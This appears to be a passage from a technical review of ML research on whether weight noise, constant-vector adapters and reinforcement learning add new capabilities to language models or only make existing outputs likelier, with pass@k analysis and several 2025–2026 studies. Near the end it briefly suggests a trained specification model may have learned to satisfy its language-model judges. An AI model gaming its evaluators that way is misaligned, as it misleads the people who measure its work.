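*J* is a table with one row per token and one column per weight. Each entry is the rate at which that token's logit changes as that weight changes. In the one-weight lake model, the only column is 2, 1 and 0, so raising *w* by 0.1 raises the first logit by 0.2 and the second by 0.1, and leaves the third unchanged.

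Noise deep inside a network reaches the logits through the hidden state. If a layer adds the vector *Ma* to the hidden state, where *M* is a matrix of weights and *a* is the layer's internal activity, then changing *M* to *M* + Δ adds an extra vector, Δ*a*. The later layers and the final normalisation transform this vector, and the output layer converts it into a shift in the logits. Noise in any part of the network therefore shifts the same logits, which helps explain why adding noise to one component works nearly as well as adding it to all of them.

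Each entry of *Jη* is a weighted sum of independent normal numbers, so it is also normal. To this approximation, weight noise is normal noise on the logits. But *J* depends on the text, so the shift changes from step to step, and tokens with similar rows in *J* move together. The experiment with a fixed bias has neither feature and still succeeds, so the gains don't depend on them, though the equation alone doesn't make the two kinds of noise equivalent.

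Dufour and colleagues tested the approximation by running OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on fixed Countdown texts. Across all positions where weight noise changed the top token, they checked how often the approximation predicted the same new token.

| Noise scale σ | New top tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 94.7% |
| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

The approximation is good at σ = 0.001, the scale they used for most of their experiments, and reasonable over part of RandOpt's range. But Gan and Isola measured solution density at σ = 0.005, where the formula would probably miss more than half of the changes. The argument therefore explains the voting results much better than it explains the density measurements.

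Adding random biases to a frozen model's logits can also produce outputs that its original output layer could not represent, because a random bias almost always moves the logits outside the subspace that the layer allows. In architectures whose weights already include a constant for each token, adding these biases would itself be a small change to the weights. For OLMo-3-7B, Dufour and colleagues used a standard deviation of 2 in their main experiments, so a typical bias can multiply or divide a token's odds by about seven, and these factors compound over a long answer. A frozen model's success with these biases therefore doesn't by itself prove that its answers were likely before, which is why the votes over ordinary samples matter so much.

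### What the reply leaves standing

Dufour and colleagues claim that the gains from voting don't require useful structure around a pretrained model, but they don't claim that there is none. They also don't explain why density rises with size at positive margins. Their language experiments stop at 7 billion weights, while the density measurements go up to 32 billion.

Zhang and colleagues provide evidence of structure that voting can't explain. For each of 25 combinations of model and task, they made 500 noisy copies, took the 50 highest-scoring ones, and repeatedly split them in half. The main directions in which the weights varied overlapped between the halves more than expected by chance in all 25 cases, but the average direction was reproducible in only 10.

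In a separate test on Countdown, Dufour and colleagues found that the selected changes were almost exactly perpendicular to one another, as were unselected ones. The two results are compatible because random directions in a space of billions of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and a weak component that many of them share can be too small to detect in any one pair but measurable across a group.

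Zhang and colleagues used the shared structure to merge the copies into a single model. Their method averages the best changes, counting those that agree with the group more heavily, and keeps the result only if it also helps on separate examples. With one answer per question, the merged models scored an average of 8.1 points higher than the originals. On Countdown, the merged Llama-3.1-8B scored 42.3%, compared with 10.7% for the best single copy.

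So there are better models close to the pretrained weights, and random noise is enough to find some of them. These models don't necessarily produce new answers. The merged OLMo-3-7B scored 78.9% on Countdown, below the 92.0% that Dufour and colleagues got by voting over samples from the original model. Its gain could come entirely from making already common answers more likely. It is not known whether merging random logit biases would work as well.

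### One constant vector per layer

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) offer a third account in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. They argue that a pretrained model already has the abilities that fine-tuning seems to add, and that fine-tuning only moves the model into a state where it uses them. On this account, random noise added to the weights could do the same by chance.

Their evidence starts from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common method of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small table Δ*W* to add to each large one. If *z(x)* is the hidden state that enters the table for prompt *x* and μ is its average over many prompts, the update adds

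ΔW z(x) = ΔW μ + ΔW (z(x) − μ)

The first term is the same for every prompt and the second varies. Gröger and colleagues trained such updates on 18 models, then kept only one of the two terms and measured how much of the improvement remained.

| What the model learned | Gain kept with only the shared term | Gain kept without it |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks with labelled answers | 85% | 61% |
| Traits, such as answering in French | 88% | 33% |
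| Simple operations, such as copying the prompt | 92% | 57% |
| An arbitrary letter cipher | 84% | 33% |
| An arbitrary lookup table | 64% | 19% |

The lookup table pairs the first letter of the prompt with an unrelated word, a rule that the base model could not already hold. It lost the most when only the shared term remained. The account predicts this, since the base model cannot supply the new content. On the 17 tasks, though, either the shared term or the varying term alone produced most of the gain, and two other ways of removing the shared term left 84% and 75% of it.

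They then trained the constant part directly, using a "shift adapter" that adds a trained vector to the hidden state at each layer, with the same vectors for every prompt and position. Its mean accuracy over the 17 tasks and 18 models was 0.746, compared with 0.745 for LoRA and 0.620 for the original models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift adapter has about 40,000 trained parameters, while LoRA has 9.2 million.

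A constant vector just before the output layer would have almost the same effect as a fixed logit bias. A vector placed earlier can affect prompts differently, because the frozen layers combine it with each prompt's hidden state. The result is good evidence that these tasks need little new computation. But all 17 tasks have a fixed set of labels, so part of the gain may come from learning which labels to use and how to write them, as on GSM8K.

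### Telling new content from old

A constant vector can also store new content. When Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters on tables of arbitrary pairs, the adapters stored about 205 entries from a 250-entry table but only 115 from a 500-entry table. Trained vectors in the prompt can also make a frozen model reproduce thousands of tokens. So if a constant vector matches LoRA, that doesn't prove the base model already had the ability.

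Tests on unseen cases distinguish the two possibilities better. A shift adapter trained on eight examples of the 26-letter lookup table correctly answered 28% of prompts whose letter it had seen and 0.1% of the rest, so it had memorised entries of the table. When trained on eight examples of a simple operation such as copying, it achieved 68% of the gain it got from 80 examples. All the test prompts were new to it, so it couldn't have memorised the answers.

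In another test, the shift adapter learned rules based on the first letter or the number of words, whose answers a linear formula could read from the unchanged model's hidden states. It stayed near chance on a rule based on the number of vowels (modulo 3), whose answer the formula couldn't read. On that rule, a larger LoRA update reached 55% and 52% accuracy in two models, compared with 37% and 36% for the shift adapter and 33% for guessing. So changing the weights can add some computation that a constant shift doesn't, though it added only a little here.

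The difference was much larger early in training. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA could make OLMo-2-7B answer in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin writing systems, while a shift adapter could do so in only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter worked for 38 to 41. Fine-tuning at the earlier point apparently had to add something that the model later learned in pretraining.

Gröger and colleagues also repeated the search with random weight noise. For each noise scale, they made 300 copies, kept the best 20, and called a copy an expert if it still wrote fluently and beat the original by at least 10 points on new examples. On GSM8K, 20% of the selected copies were experts on average. The share was 87% for Qwen2.5-3B, 25% for Qwen2.5-7B and 12% for Qwen3.6-27B, so it did not rise steadily with size. However, a strong model has less room to gain 10 points.

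On the traits, operations and arbitrary rules, only 1.3% passed. Most of the successes were on behaviours whose trained vector still worked after a considerable change in its length or direction, and such behaviours are easier to produce by chance. No noisy copy of any of the 18 models passed for answering in French, although a trained vector could make the same frozen weights produce that behaviour.

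## Whether reinforcement learning adds outputs or makes existing ones likelier

Much of language models' recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which makes answers that pass an automatic check more probable. Researchers disagree about whether this training lets a model produce solutions it couldn't produce before or only makes the solutions it could already produce more likely.

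Under unrestricted sampling, a model can produce any string even before reinforcement learning, so training cannot literally add outputs. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore ask whether training raises a correct solution's probability from negligible to high enough for the solution to appear in a feasible number of samples.

### Counting solutions with pass@k

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts is correct is

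pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers measure the chance that at least one of several samples solves a problem, and average it over all the problems in a test. A solution with a probability of 0.001 appears in one sample 0.1% of the time and at least once in 1,024 samples about 64% of the time. Someone who draws only one sample will therefore almost always conclude that the model can't solve the problem, even though drawing 1,024 would usually show that it can.

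The ranking of two models can therefore change with *k*. Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves one 20% of the time and the other 1% of the time. After training, the rates are 90% and 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, though, the original model averages 96% and the trained one only 51%, because the trained model still almost never solves the harder problem.

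Nobody knows *p* exactly, so researchers draw *n* samples, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The result is the share of all groups of *k* samples that contain a correct answer, and it is right on average. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and *k* = 3, 56 of the 120 possible groups contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 0.533. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the earlier formula would give 0.488, and estimates made that way are too low on average. When *k* equals *n*, the estimate for a single problem can only be 0 or 1, so the curve is noisiest at its right-hand end, which is the part that matters most in this dispute.

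### Curves that cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, using up to 1,024 samples per problem. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 8B on six mathematics tests, and other models on programming and on problems with images. With one sample per problem, the trained models did better. As the number of samples rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva test, the original 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 samples than its trained version did.

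The gap widened during training. The table follows Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems from Omni-MATH and gives the percentage solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

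After training, the model could solve fewer problems within 256 attempts, even among those it had trained on. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), may explain this. In this run, it sampled eight answers to each problem and rewarded those that scored above the group's average. If all eight were wrong, the problem contributed nothing to the weight update. A solution with a probability of 0.001 appears in a group of eight only 0.8% of the time, and updates from other problems can make it even rarer.

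Yue and colleagues also compared which problems models solved before and after training. On the AIME24 competition, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems before and 19 after, and all 19 were among the 23. On a sample of programming problems, another model solved 23 before and 20 after, and only one of the 20 was new.

Some of the correct AIME answers could be lucky guesses. Answers to that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picked one at random would have a success rate of 0.001 and would get about 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore removed 12 problems that looked guessable and read the reasoning on the hardest remaining ones that each model had solved. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to five problems, and the trained model to four. The base model wasn't just guessing, then, but these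 numbers are too small to show that it solves more problems than the trained model. The programming results are stronger evidence, because a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

Their results are also less uniform than their summary suggests. When they compared six training algorithms on Qwen2.5-7B, all six trained models slightly beat the base model at 256 samples on MATH500, and three did so on new Omni-MATH problems. The decoding rule may explain some of the losses elsewhere. With top-p at 0.95, a model that gives one token more than 95% probability can't pick any other at that step, and post-training makes such steps more common. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's helped only slightly, so lower variety doesn't explain the whole loss.

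Unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-weight model trained by distillation, meaning on solutions written by a stronger model, scored higher than its base model at every *k*. A model of this size can therefore produce more solutions than it did after reinforcement learning in these runs.

### Problems gained and lost

Wu and colleagues sort each question into one of four groups, based on whether the model solves it at least once in a fixed number of samples before training and whether it does so after training.

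- Preserved questions are solved both before and after.
- Expanded support means that only the trained model solves the question.
- Shrunk support means that only the starting model does.
- Absent support means that neither does.

They took up to 16,384 samples per question, although some comparisons used only 256. The table shows the counts for four of their eight trained models.

| Trained model | Preserved | Expanded | Shrunk | Absent |
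|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses exceeded gains in all eight models, but some of the gains and losses are due to chance. If a model solves a question within the sample budget half the time, two identical copies of it will get different results on that question half the time. Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the evidence of a real change is the difference between them. A split of 48 gains to 175 losses is far too uneven to be chance, but 16 to 23 could be.

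Mingjie Liu and colleagues, who developed ProRL, argued in 2025 that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve. The results of Wu and colleagues support this for some tasks. On three kinds of puzzle, including one version of graph colouring, the first ProRL model stayed ahead of its starting model up to the largest number of samples shown. On a harder version of graph colouring, it answered 96% of questions correctly in one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, it scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% and the starting model scored 40%.

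### Finishing, reliability and reach

A length limit can make a model look less capable than it is, because answers it cuts off count as wrong. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) separates this effect from others in 20 publicly released models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, each of which started from a model that already wrote out long reasoning. A model's score is the share of answers it finishes times the share of finished answers that are right. For example, if a model finishes 50% of its answers and gets 60% of those right, it scores 30%. If after training it finishes 80% and gets 65% of those right, it scores 52%. Of the 22-point gain, 19.5 points come from finishing more answers (0.30 × 0.65) and 2.5 from greater accuracy on finished answers (0.50 × 0.05).

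Yang measures reach separately, by taking the trained model's score on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, then subtracting the starting model's score on problems where the trained model did the same. Eight attempts will all miss a solution that has a 10% chance per attempt about 43% of the time, and the subtraction cancels out much of this luck.

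With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in scores. On problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 0.68 at that limit and the starting models scored 0.44. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 0.80 on the same problems. Where the starting models already finished nearly all their answers, most of the gain was in reliability.

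Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. In most of them, the starting model also solved the problem when given more attempts, and others were due to the form of the answer. Only five cases remained, two of them from ProRL v2.

However, reach excludes any problem that the starting model never solved if it left some attempts at it unfinished. These problems account for a tenth to a third of the gain. Including them would raise ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points at the length limit used in its training, but reach would stay below 2 points for the models whose starting versions nearly always finished.

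### Recall of facts

Factual questions are a cleaner test than mathematics, because a model usually can't work out an unfamiliar fact by reasoning. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three models with 7 to 8 billion weights to answer factual questions directly. They removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions. Accuracy on the Natural Questions test still rose by 13 to 16 points.

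After training, one or two samples did as well as 16 or 32 had before, and by 256 samples the gap between the trained and untrained models had narrowed considerably. The training had mostly raised the probability of facts the models had picked up in pretraining. With greedy decoding, the trained models correctly answered 6% to 13% of the test questions whose correct answer hadn't appeared in 128 samples before training. Apart from lucky guesses, these facts must have been in the weights already, since the training questions didn't cover them.

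Such rare answers were also the most useful for training. Questions with no correct answer in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain. Over many rounds, some correct answers did appear, and training reinforced them. Training did not clearly improve accuracy on SimpleQA, where the original models were right only about 4% to 5% of the time.

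### Objectives that reward rare successes

The narrowing may come partly from what the training maximises. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average of *p*, which is pass@1. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximising the logarithm of *p* instead, which equals

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Each power (1 − p)^k is the probability that *k* attempts all fail, so maximising the logarithm raises pass@k for every *k*, with a weight of 1/k. Standard training keeps only the first term. The new method, MaxRL, keeps the first *T* terms, and *T* grows with the number of samples per problem. The table, based on the paper's formulas, shows how strongly each method pushes up a problem's success rate.

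| Current success rate | Standard | GRPO | MaxRL with T = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 31.6 | 15.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 31.6 | 1.0 |

GRPO gives equal weight to problems the model almost always solves and problems it almost never solves. The researchers suspect that this contributes to the loss of rare solutions, though they haven't tested it in detail. They trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on about 50,000 mathematics problems and evaluated each on four tests. In seven of the eight combinations of model and test, MaxRL improved pass@k over both the base model and the GRPO version. GRPO did worse than the base model at large *k*. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't inevitably make a model lose rare solutions.

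Other researchers train on pass@k directly. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) reduced the noise in such training and improved pass@256 over an earlier method of the same kind, by 5.2% for one model and 2.4% for another. Because the comparison is with that method, these gains don't show how much the models improved on their starting points.

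### Search agents and program specifications

The strongest claims that reinforcement learning adds outputs come from tasks other than competition mathematics. *KARL* (2026), a report from Databricks, describes agents that search large document collections over many steps. Databricks trained them from an open model, GLM 4.5 Air, and measured the best score among *k* attempts. On a task that involved writing biomedical reports, the trained agent's best of two attempts beat the starting model's best of 16. On another search task, 37.2% of the questions the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts became at least partly solvable, although Databricks had left those questions out of training.

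Sixteen attempts are too few to show whether reinforcement learning added outputs or made existing ones likelier, because the curves in Yue and colleagues' paper often crossed only at tens or hundreds of samples. A solution with a probability of 0.01 per attempt has an 85% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. With another 16 attempts, the starting model would probably have solved some of the questions that Databricks counts as newly solvable.

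Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*, drew more samples per problem. They trained models to turn a description of a programming problem into a formal specification in Lean, a language whose statements a computer can check. Their larger model, with 27 billion weights, first learned from examples and then went through reinforcement learning. With 256 samples for each of the 300 test problems, the final model solved 33 problems that the model it started from did not, and missed 1 that the starting model solved. The final model solved 88.2% of the problems in eight attempts, more than the 85.7% that the starting model solved in 256.

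The reward probably helped because a specification that compiled but failed a later check still earned partial credit, so the model could improve on a problem before it had solved it. In 37% of the groups of specification attempts, no attempt fully succeeded. The model would have learned nothing from those groups under an all-or-nothing reward, but partial credit distinguished better attempts from worse ones in 87.9% of them. The model also practised repairing its own failed attempts, using error messages and feedback.

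This is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can make available solutions that were out of practical reach, but the scoring is imperfect. Language models judged part of each specification in training and in the final test. Experts confirmed only 90 of 100 accepted specifications, and with 256 attempts, one mistaken acceptance can make a problem count as solved. The final model may also have learned to satisfy these particular judges. But such errors would have to be very unevenly distributed to explain a split of 33 to 1.

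### Why the results differ

The starting model limits how much expansion a test can detect. If it already solves nearly every problem in a few thousand attempts, as on some of the mathematics tests, few unsolved problems remain for training to make solvable. Wang and colleagues' 27-billion-weight model had much more room to improve, because it solved only 14.3% of the problems in four attempts before any training on specifications. The models in Yang's study had already learned from stronger models' reasoning or from other extensive training, which leaves less for reinforcement learning to add.

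The answer also depends on whether we compare individual steps or whole outputs. Suppose a proof needs three unusual steps, each with a probability of 0.001 given the steps before it. By the chain rule, the probability of all three is one in a billion. If training on easier problems raises the probability of each step to one half, the probability of all three becomes one in eight. The model could already produce each step before this training, but the whole proof was too unlikely to sample in practice and now appears regularly.

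Yang's results are consistent with reinforcement learning making existing steps likelier. On problems that the starting model solved in one to four of eight attempts, language-model readers identified 26 steps that decided the trained model's success, and all 26 also appeared in the starting model's attempts. But together, the likelier steps rarely produced solutions to problems that had been out of reach. Gröger and colleagues' success with constant vectors also suggests that much fine-tuning draws on abilities a model already has.

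Most of this evidence comes from open models with 1 to 32 billion weights and modest amounts of training. Yang notes that a much larger scale may matter, and the training runs behind the leading models of 2026 were far larger. None of the studies compared a leading model with its own starting point, which would also take a lot of computation. If a solution took a million tokens to write, 10,000 attempts by the starting model would take 10 billion tokens, and even if they all failed, the model could still have up to about a 0.03% chance of producing the solution on each attempt.
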